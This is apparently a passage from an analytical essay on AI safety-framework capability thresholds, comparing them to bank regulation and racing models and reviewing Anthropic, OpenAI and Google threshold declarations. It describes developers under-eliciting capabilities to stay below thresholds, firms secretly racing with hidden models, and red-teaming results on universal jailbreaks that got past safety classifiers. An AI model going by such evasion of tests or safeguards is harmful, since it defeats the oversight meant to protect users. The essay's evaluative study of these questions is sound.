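*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) reports that banks just below the thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher rates on commercial loans. Ballew and colleagues also found slower growth around $10 billion, but they saw no change in loan rates on two other measures. They concluded that banks had held back their investments in securities, not their lending.

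Most of the banks only delayed crossing the $10 billion threshold. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks slowed their growth by taking in fewer deposits, then crossed quickly by buying larger and riskier banks. This matches the prediction that a fixed threshold replaces small steps with a jump.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used the bunching to estimate what the rules cost. From about 40,000 quarterly observations between 2001 and 2019, they put the cost at 0.41 per cent of annual profits at $10 billion and another 0.11 per cent at $50 billion. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, that comes to $4.16 million a year, roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers. The banks' own estimates were usually much higher. As a check, the researchers looked for bunching at $20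 billion and $40 billion, where no rule begins, and found none.

In their model, such a small cost can keep banks from growing past the threshold because a bank at its most profitable size loses almost nothing by shrinking a little. A bank stays at the threshold if the rules would take more than 1 − (1 + *d*)e⁻ᵈ of its profits, where *d* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its preferred size to the threshold. This share is close to *d*²/2 when *d* is small. A cost of 0.41 per cent of profits gives a *d* of about 0.093, so a bank that would otherwise grow to almost $11 billion stops at $10 billion.

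In the AI illustration, every point of capability was worth $10 million, so even a small reduction is expensive. If customers move quickly to the best model, the first point a developer gives up might be the most expensive. An AI developer would then hold back less than a bank facing the same cost.

When regulators move a threshold, banks start to bunch below the new one. In 2019, American regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. According to the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (2026), bunching then eased below $50 billion and appeared below $100 billion and, more weakly, below $250 billion. Crossing $100 billion brings new requirements, while crossing $250 billion mostly tightens existing ones. A framework that adds safeguards in smaller steps should therefore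 give AI developers less reason to avoid each step.

Banks may also have helped move the threshold. Alvero and colleagues note that participants in policy debates widely cited banks' own cost estimates, which the banks may have inflated, and that this promoted efforts to relax the rules. An AI company can rewrite its own framework without persuading Congress.

### Counted sizes and judged abilities

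The comparison with AI fails most clearly on measurement. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* describes asset thresholds as objective and transparent, with little opportunity for regulatory arbitrage, though they can create "cliff" effects. A capability threshold can create the same cliff but lacks an objective measure. A bank can also control its size by turning away deposits, whereas a developer learns what a model can do only after paying to train it. Both differences make it harder for AI developers to actually stay under a threshold and easier for them to have a model classified as under it. Even an employee count is unreliable when a company reports its own and nobody checks it, as the French tax returns showed, and developers' capability tests have no equivalent of social security records to check them against.

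Avoidance would also be harder to detect. In 2016, the New York Fed could find no systematic evidence either way at the $50 billion or $250 billion thresholds, because only a handful of banks were near them. Frontier AI developers are even fewer, and they use different tests, so a lack of visible bunching among their models would be weak evidence that they don't avoid thresholds.

Some bunching may be desirable. Liberty Street Economics cites a suggestion by Jeremy Stein, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, that rules that get stricter as banks grow could be a good way to discourage them from growing too large. A threshold that kept AI models from gaining a dangerous ability would be useful even if it never led anyone to build a safeguard. Under-elicitation and favourable classification have no such benefit, because the dangerous model still exists and may reach users without the protections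 it needs.

### Precautionary activation

Developers sometimes err on the side of caution. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, it had run only a few days of internal tests. A company trying to avoid the threshold could have called those results inconclusive and continued testing. The announcement was potentially burdensome for OpenAI because the safeguards for "Critical" models also apply during development.

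A precautionary rule, which requires a developer to act unless it can rule out a crossing, gives a company that wants to avoid obligations a reason to improve its tests. Suppose a threshold is at 50 points and the tests have a margin of error of 5 points either way. A developer that wants proof of a crossing won't act until the measured score passes 55, while one that must rule out a crossing acts at 45. If poor testing doubles the margin to 10, the first developer can wait until 60, but the second has to act at 40. The rule is less effective against under-elicitation, which lowers the score itself. If weak testing measures a 52-point model at 38 and the margin is still 5, even the second developer won't act, because the top of the range is only 43.

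Sceptics can also explain some precautionary activations. If the safeguards are nearly ready, applying them may cost less than the extra weeks of testing needed to rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, so a developer that cares only about profit would also apply them. Astra fits this explanation less well if the safeguards for the "Critical" level were expensive. Even then, the Hugging Face breach only a month earlier had made it especially risky to understate a model's hacking skill. Sceptics would have more trouble explaining a precautionary activation that followed no incident and required safeguards the developer was still far from finishing.

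## The view that competition sets the pace

If a developer holds a model back at a capability threshold, a competitor may release a similar one first and win the customers. On this view, a developer's position relative to its rivals affects its effort more than any threshold does. It speeds up when a rival is close or ahead, and slows down only if it expects the others to slow down too. Its safety framework might describe those decisions accurately but have had little influence on them.

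Some company leaders say that competition sets their pace. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which everyone slows down. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these answers as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do. However, the answers committed the speakers to nothing and put the blame on other companies. Formal models can at least show when the excuse would be true.

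### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so every team can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

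Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and if that value is above 1, the team chooses full safety. With *μ* = 1, the formulas for this case and for better-informed teams give the following chances of disaster.

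| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the model, more enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and so do more teams in most cases. Information about rivals also adds to the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. But each team chooses only once and cannot react to the others, whereas real developers see each other's releases and can change speed many times.

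### Two firms and a rising safety level

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other by continuously choosing a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Each firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety work advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than a racing firm. Once the more capable firm passes the level safety work has reached, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

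The economists call this level the "safety threshold", though "safety level" is a less confusing name. It represents the state of safety research and of society's preparations. Unlike a capability threshold in a company's framework, it isn't set by any company, and passing it creates a danger without triggering any obligation.

A firm with capability *A* facing a rival with capability *B* earns profits at the rate exp(*αA* − *βB*), where *α* sets how strongly its own progress raises its profits and *β* how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. The firm discounts future profits at rate *r*. In the simplest version of the model, the risk of disaster is a constant *λ* whenever the leading firm is above the safety level, and zero otherwise.

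In an example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, both firms start exactly at the safety level. If both pace, advancing at the same speed as safety work, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with no risk, and each firm is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times its current rate of profit. If both race forever, profits grow twice as fast but may end at any time, and that multiple is 1/(2 + *λ*).

| Risk *λ* | Value of racing | Value of pacing | What can last |
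|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing, but not racing by both firms in all circumstances |

An outcome is an equilibrium if neither firm would do better by changing its own plan. The results change at two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.5 and (1 − *g*)*α* = 1. A firm that slows from full speed to the pace of safety work gives up half a unit of capability per unit of time, which lowers its profit growth by 1. If its rival also slows, it regains 0.5. Slowing together therefore makes sense once the risk is above 0.5, but slowing alone only once it is above 1.

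### Why slowing down alone fails

At a risk of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced, but either may do better by racing. If they are level and only one slows down, the other still takes them both past the safety level, so the slower firm faces the same danger and earns less.

A firm that is ahead has more influence, because if it paces, there is no risk until its rival catches up and passes the safety level. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a leader at 0.20, exactly at the safety level, and a follower at 0.10. The risk in their example grows with distance above the safety level, but a constant risk of 0.9 gives the same figures. If the leader paces, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing at once. By the same formulas, the leader would get about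 0.370 if the follower also paced after catching up. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do at that point.

Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the advice, mostly aimed at the US government, to race towards artificial general intelligence. That advice assumes, among other things, that somebody else is racing or probably will. At a risk of 0.9, two firms that believe this about each other will both race, making both beliefs true.

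The same threat can also keep both firms pacing. If both pace until one starts racing, and both race forever after that, then neither gains by racing first at a risk of 0.9. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. At a risk of 1.2, a leader can gain from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so universal racing is unstable even without a threat.

Firms that are willing to pause can still leave it too late for pausing to be worthwhile. If the risk is 0.9 and two firms are level with each other but already above the safety level, pausing leaves them in danger until safety work catches up. By the paper's formulas, waiting is worth less than racing forever once they are more than about 0.06 units of capability above the safety level. Racing firms cover that distance in about 0.12 units of time. A company's capability threshold that took effect only after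 that point would call for a slowdown that neither firm wanted.

### Models that rivals cannot see

Developers often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead for the whole lag before its rival can respond. The rival may then race too, but it won't close the gap.

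In the example with a risk of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4*L*), where *L* is the lag, so it beats the 0.4 from pacing once *L* is above about 0.61. The longest lag at which pacing survives shrinks quickly as the risk falls. It is only about 0.09 at a risk of 0.6, while above a risk of 1 pacing can survive any lag. These figures don't convert directly into months, because the model's unit of time has no fixed length. If firms discounted profits at 30 per cent a year, a lag of 0.61 would be about six years, but two racing firms' profits would then grow by only about 10 per cent a year.

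The model also assumes that a hidden system is harmless until its developer deploys it. That assumption is too optimistic, because the Hugging Face breach happened during a test. If undeployed systems are dangerous too, a firm that cheats puts itself in danger sooner, which makes cheating less attractive. But its rival would also be in danger without knowing it.

Fudenberg and Koh had studied secrecy differently in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, so both firms may race until disaster is certain. If each firm thinks the other is quite likely to be a fanatic who never stops, they always race to ruin. With more trust, they may either stop immediately or race endlessly. Somewhat faster news can then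 make firms less willing to stop early, because each loses less by waiting for the other to stop. Stopping early becomes an equilibrium again only when news is very fast.

Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest, which seems to contradict this. But their race has a single round, so learning that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut corners. In a continuing race, a firm that can see its rival can also slow down when the rival does. Their result may suit a final sprint in which the winner takes everything, while the Fudenberg and Koh models better suit companies that release model after model.

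### How large each motive might be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the incentives to race. In the model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI is better than human scientists in every field. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster at any lab destroys what all three have.

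Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce cumulative risk for a lab to accept it. With *N* labs, the required reduction is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, this is about 8.3 per cent a month.

| Reason to race | Part of the formula | Size, per cent a month |
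|---|---|---|
| Getting profits sooner | *r* | 0.25 |
| Ignoring the danger to other labs | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 |
| Winning the prize from rivals | *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | 7.5 |

If the labs followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint value, only the first reason would remain. They would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 per cent.

The 7.5 rests on Gan's assumption that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan chose a value of *κ* that would make them do so, so the figure is what the contest would have to contribute if that assumption were right. The 75 per cent also comes from a scenario, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. Even within the model, the importance of the contest depends on the order in which factors are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in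 risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the labs have started to count the full danger of their own research closes only 39 per cent. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, the two figures fall to 69 and 20 per cent.

Gan also finds that if one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule and the others are free to respond, they reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The risk falls only to 57 per cent. A single company that kept a promise to slow down would therefore reduce the risk, but by much less than all three would together.

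The other result is that raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power makes the labs race harder. Research rises from 50 to 75 per cent of the total, leaving less for customers. Risk still falls, from 75 to about 54 per cent. But if this is right, a threshold that raises safety investment could also speed up development, because rushing by a month is less dangerous than before.

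### Revenue, investors, customers and staff

Gan's single prize represents several commercial pressures, the most direct of which is revenue. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, *β* measures how much a firm loses when its rival improves, which should be higher if customers switch easily. Raising *β* from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves the second at 1. Stronger competition for customers therefore widens the range of risks at which both firms would gain from slowing down together but may still race.

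If customers build their products around one model and find it hard to leave, a developer could delay without losing the customers it already has, but it would have more reason to reach new ones first. In Gan's calibration, a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third when all three are level. The lead helps but does not guarantee a win, as one would expect if some customers later move to a better model.

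A developer that slows down can also earn money by moving chips from research to serving paying customers. At a lab that spends half its computing power on research, this could free a lot of capacity. Gan leaves that income out of the labs' objective, which may overstate how much they would hurry. But customers might pay less for the extra capacity if a rival has a better model.

Investors' impatience has little effect in either calculation, though they are often blamed for it. It accounts directly for only 0.25 of Gan's 8.3 per cent, and under constant risk the discount rate does not affect Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs. The need to keep raising money is probably more important. Fudenberg and Koh assume that development costs nothing, so a firm that pauses can always start again. A real developer that falls behind might be unable to finance its next training run, which would turn a short delay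 into a permanent loss.

A company that slows down may lose researchers who want to work on the most advanced models, but one that races could lose some of the people it needs to do so safely. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI and other labs in 2024, saying that commercial timelines were taking priority over safety. Fudenberg and Koh also cite a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies in favour of developing the tools to pace AI.

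None of these models uses data on how many customers, investors or researchers a month's delay would cost a developer. They show how each pressure could work, but ranking the pressures is mostly guesswork.

### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online to play a simple race game. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won a prize, and players who were level shared it.

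Each Unsafe choice increased a player's own risk of a setback. Only players who won or tied could have a setback, and it wiped out everything they had earned. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 90 per cent group, someone who always chose Unsafe and won would lose everything nine times out of ten, yet participants still chose Unsafe often.

Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants did not choose Unsafe significantly less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rivals. For a player who was level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival's last choice had been Unsafe.

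The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about 27 to 34 per cent higher odds of choosing Unsafe, depending on the statistical model. This result was barely significant in one model (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the idea that people match a rival's risky behaviour than to the idea that being behind makes them reckless.

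The game also provides little evidence about how people treat a shared danger. Each player's setback hurt only that player, whereas a disaster in the Fudenberg and Koh model ruins both firms. And the game had no safety rule that took effect at a certain level of progress, so it cannot show whether a threshold would have restrained anyone.

### Doubts about the assumptions

The industry has more than two serious competitors. In Gan's calibration, two labs use 11 per cent of their computing power for research, three use 50 per cent and four use 95 per cent, the model's maximum. These figures assume that adding a lab does not by itself increase the danger. If it does, each lab may do less research as the number of labs grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. The gaps between competitors also matter. Stafford and Trager (2022), who study rivalry between great powers,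 find that when the rewards are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the risk and agree on it. If one firm instead believes the risk is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.3, the optimist races because it prefers racing to pacing. The pessimist's best response at 0.9 is to race as well, so one optimist is enough to prevent pacing. This gives capability thresholds a possible role even if competition sets the pace. A test result that convinced the optimist that the risk was 0.9 would make pacing possible, whatever obligations came with the result. Under-elicitation would work against pacing by keeping the optimist's estimate low.

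Tan doubts that developers would slow down even if they agreed there was a danger and it was growing. Suppose deploying first is worth 10, deploying second is worth nothing, and a disaster would hurt both developers equally whoever caused it. However terrible the disaster, deploying first is still worth 10 more than deploying second, because the harm is the same either way. Tan concludes that smaller disasters would not stop the race either, a prediction tested by the pauses of 2026. Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether restraint makes a disaster less likely. Restraint achieves nothing if a rival will take the same risk anyway, but if the rival would also rather protect its profits, a higher risk gives both a reason to hold back. Tan's assumption that second place is almost worthless seems too strong for companies whose customers can switch back.

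Firms in the Fudenberg and Koh model do not invest in safety, which is the model's biggest gap for a study of safety investment. The safety level rises at the fixed rate *g* whatever they do. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 in the worked example lowers the two cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, so pacing becomes possible at a risk of 0.3. A developer able to speed up safety work could therefore make it easier for its rival to slow down too. But the rival would benefit without doing that work, so each firm might leave it to the other.

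## Whether safeguards are ready before a threshold is reached

If thresholds bring safety work forward, a developer should start on safeguards before it knows which model will need them, and finish them by the day it releases that model. The crossings that Anthropic and OpenAI declared between May 2025 and February 2026, and an alert that Google reported in 2025, allow a rough test. The test compares the dates of the first public warning that a threshold was near, the declaration that a model had or might have reached it, and the model's release. Nearly all of these dates come from the developers, mostly from system cards, which they publish at release to describe a model's tests and safeguards.

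### The week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic had its first scare in mid-February 2025, when Amodei learned on Slack that senior members of the safety team were worried about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model was only days from release, and they feared it could help people create bioweapons if it lacked the right safeguards. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) says Anthropic was rushing to keep up with competitors' releases. The company was also closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion, according to the full article in Bloomberg Businessweek.

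Anthropic's testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz at the time. They worked in a hotel room with experts from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and Amodei joined by video. The testers offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours, which would have kept the release on schedule. Amodei says he answered, "If you do that, you will not do a good job." After almost a week, the team decided that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late. Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek that the delay was "painful".

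Much of this account comes from Amodei, and it flatters him, except that the alarm came so late. An early warning threshold is supposed to prevent this kind of surprise. If the testers had confirmed their fears, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 safeguards that it had not yet activated. It would have had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or hold it back.

In the system card, Anthropic judged the model "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. In one uplift study, novices who used a model did somewhat better than those without one, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Some outside experts thought the model made too many critical errors to guide anyone through the whole process, while others saw notable improvements in parts of it. Anthropic does not publish some of its pass marks for these tests, so the public cannot tell how far the model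 was from the threshold.

In the same card, Anthropic warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would require ASL-3 safeguards. It also reported significant progress towards having them ready.

### Three months to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, about three months after that warning. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided soon after the February launch to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model, whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted the protections in place before they were required, and it wanted to start improving them early. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside red teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had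 reached the threshold.

Anthropic had been building the safeguards for much longer than three months. Amodei described the hiring for them in 2023. Before the February warning, Anthropic's researchers had published a method for training the classifiers, and 405 invited red teamers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who could get past the ASL-3 classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had assessed as not needing them. This is good evidence that the classifiers, at least, existed before the model they were meant for.

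To build a classifier, engineers first divided possible uses into prohibited, clearly harmless, and permissible but close to dangerous. They then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained language models on them to tell the kinds apart. The classifiers check users' messages and the model's answers, and can block an answer while the model is producing it. At first they covered only biological weapons. Slower, more accurate classifiers check conversations afterwards, when no customer is waiting. Staff vet organisations that need exemptions.

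These defences mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on almost any question in a field. The test results are encouraging but indirect. In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four answered all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. However, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that the challenge used earlier classifiers. The deployed classifiers were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat. The nearly final classifiers blocked 98.3 per cent of a set of attacks that had worked against an early version, compared with 93.1 per cent for the system that the 405 red teamers had attacked.

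Anthropic also tested how quickly it could repair the classifiers. Training on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Making a new classifier took under an hour and evaluating it took another one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. The repair also made the classifier block more harmless material, and false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

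Even with these repairs, Anthropic expected that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on up to 10 to 20% of days, or 36 to 73 days a year. Anthropic considers this acceptable because it thinks an amateur would need help over weeks or months and would keep losing access. If a single afternoon of advice were enough, an attacker could wait for a day when a jailbreak was available.

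Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls. A second person has to approve access to the model weights, employees' computers run only approved software, and limits on outgoing data make it slow to copy something as large as a model. The data limits were still "preliminary" at launch, and the company expected to tighten them until a thief would have great difficulty taking the weights unnoticed.

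Whether the safeguards count as ready depends on the standard, which Anthropic had revised eight days before the launch. The standard required the company to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm, and acknowledged that a stricter reading was possible. Outside auditors had suggested improvements to the early design of the security controls, but Anthropic itself judged the finished safeguards sufficient.

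### ChatGPT agent and a series of small steps

OpenAI had also given notice in February 2025, with its "on the cusp" warning about deep research. On 17 July, it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks, and treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent met its definition of "High". But each recent model had been a little more capable than the last, and OpenAI reasoned that several small steps could add up to crossing the threshold. This reasoning guards against a weakness of any fixed threshold, that no single update may look large enough to matter.

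The test results would have allowed a different decision. On one set of virology questions, the agent scored no higher than earlier models. It set a record on questions about faulty laboratory procedures but remained below the median expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for the older o3 model. Seven experts who spent three to five hours with an unrestricted version thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set back a semi-experienced user by months.

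SecureBio's work also shows how easily testers can underestimate a model by accident. The product apparently changed during part of SecureBio's testing, and the agent began answering after about 15 seconds of thought instead of searching at length. Its scores on the affected questions fell below o3's. SecureBio noticed the change, but a less careful tester might have reported that the agent was weaker than its predecessor.

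OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and added two layers of monitoring to all its traffic. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the answer. The classifier caught 96 per cent of biological content, and the reasoning model caught about 84 per cent of the dangerous examples in a set chosen to be difficult. On the harder of two tests of its refusal training, the agent gave unsafe answers 12 per cent of the time. If these failures were independent and the rates held for the same requests, about 2 per cent of those requests would get through all three defences. But attackers look for prompts that defeat several defences at once, so the figure for a skilled attacker could be much higher.

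Outside testers did find such prompts. Over four rounds of testing, the UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. The institute could read the monitor's private reasoning and the text of OpenAI's policy, which ordinary attackers cannot. OpenAI fixed all seven, but when it wrote the card it had not yet given the institute the updated system for further tests. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses. It judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on one kind of monitoring.

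The institute began by attacking an earlier version of the safeguards on o3. So OpenAI, like Anthropic, tested its defences on one model before applying the full requirements to the next. OpenAI says the wider effort began more than a year before the launch. Some of it was still unfinished in July, including a programme to give trusted biologists a less restricted version.

OpenAI also ran a trial in which people without a biology background answered questions about making abrin and anthrax. On abrin, they scored 50.5 per cent with the agent and 44.7 per cent without it. On anthrax, they scored 36.9 per cent with it and 37.8 per cent without it. OpenAI designed the trial to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The participants also used a version of the product close to release, apparently with its safeguards on. The result is therefore better evidence that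 the safeguards worked than that the model lacked the ability.

Outsiders disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* called the classification a "significant step". Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in a public post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that releasing the agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

*ChatGPT Agent* (2025), a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, asks why OpenAI did not act sooner. It notes that o3, released in April, had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and that OpenAI had never explained why that model did not give meaningful help. If o3 had already reached the threshold, OpenAI's safeguards were about three months late. The post also criticises OpenAI for not stating whether it met its own "High" standard for security.

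OpenAI made the same decision about GPT-5's reasoning model that August, and again reported no definitive evidence that the model had reached "High". The safeguards were already in use by then, and extending them to another model presumably took much less effort than building them had.

### Cybersecurity at OpenAI and Google

In July 2025, OpenAI still placed ChatGPT agent below "High" in cybersecurity. The agent did about as well as o3 on hacking puzzles, and no model could break into a simulated online shop without being given part of the solution. In December, OpenAI warned that its next models might reach "High". On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. It monitored use and restricted the most sensitive work to verified security professionals.

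Access limits matter more here than in biology because few customers need help with dangerous pathogens, but finding a software flaw is the same task whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. A filter strict enough to stop every attacker would also block many paying programmers. About two months passed between the warning and the release, but as at Anthropic, we can't tell from this interval alone how long the work took.

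Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Its case is different because the model card reported that the model had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, not the critical level itself. Google thought a revised version might reach the critical level within "the next few months". *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's response: "we have accelerated our mitigation efforts and are putting in place our response plan."

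Google's response fits the view that thresholds bring safety work forward. It named the alert as its reason for speeding up, before the model reached the critical level. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic linked the speed of its work so directly to one alert, although Anthropic came close in February 2025 when it cited its test results as a reason to speed up work on its classifiers. But Google gave no figures for staff, money or time, so outsiders cannot tell how large the change was. The phrase "putting in place" also suggests that the plan was incomplete when the alert came. With only a few months' notice, a safeguard that took a year to build would be ready in time only if Google had already started on it.

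Newman and colleagues regard developers' early safeguards as an implicit admission that the risks are real. They think private companies should not decide alone what is safe enough, and that independent bodies should help set thresholds and monitor how close models are to them. They also recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for uncertain measurements.

### Early investment or a vague threshold

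Anthropic and OpenAI declared crossings in this period only as a precaution. Neither claimed to have shown that a model had reached a threshold.

The favourable reading is that the companies had invested early, since nobody can build classifiers, staff a vetting process and restrict access to model weights in the few days before a launch. Both had working safeguards when they released the models, and both had tested versions of those safeguards on earlier models. This supports the view that thresholds lead companies to start work earlier, though it can't show how much either company would have done without a threshold.

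Activating safeguards before tests have settled whether a model needs them is weaker evidence of caution when the safeguards are already built, because it may also be the cheaper option. Suppose running the safeguards until the next model would cost *F* in computing power and lost customers. More testing would delay the release at a cost of *D* and would clear the model, by showing that it doesn't need the safeguards, with probability *p*. A developer that activates the safeguards at once pays *F*. One that tests first pays *D*, plus *F* if the model isn't cleared, for an expected cost of *D* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Immediate activation is therefore cheaper whenever *pF* is less than *D*. If *F* is $20 million and *D* is $10 million, even a developer that cares only about profit should activate the safeguards at once unless the chance of clearing the model is above 50 per cent.

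Anthropic's behaviour fits this calculation. The company noted that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to establish whether the model has reached it. In February it spent almost a week on urgent tests and delayed a release. In May it had safeguards ready, so it could release Opus 4 with them before it finished testing. It reserved the right to return to the lower standard if the tests showed that the model did not need the higher one. The February delay may have encouraged the change in approach, though Anthropic did not give it as a reason.

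A sceptic would say the thresholds are too vague for anyone to tell when a model reaches them. A company could then describe each model as below the threshold until its safeguards were ready, and only then declare a possible crossing. Safeguards would always appear to be ready on time, whatever the models could do. In every declared case here, the company did announce its decision when it released the model.

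But the thresholds were clear enough for the companies to distinguish between models to some extent. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 and found that Sonnet's smaller improvement was not close to the level of concern. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology but not in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If either company had wanted only to look careful, it could have applied the stricter classification more broadly. The companies could probably identify a range of capability in which a model might have reached the threshold, but not the exact point at which it did.

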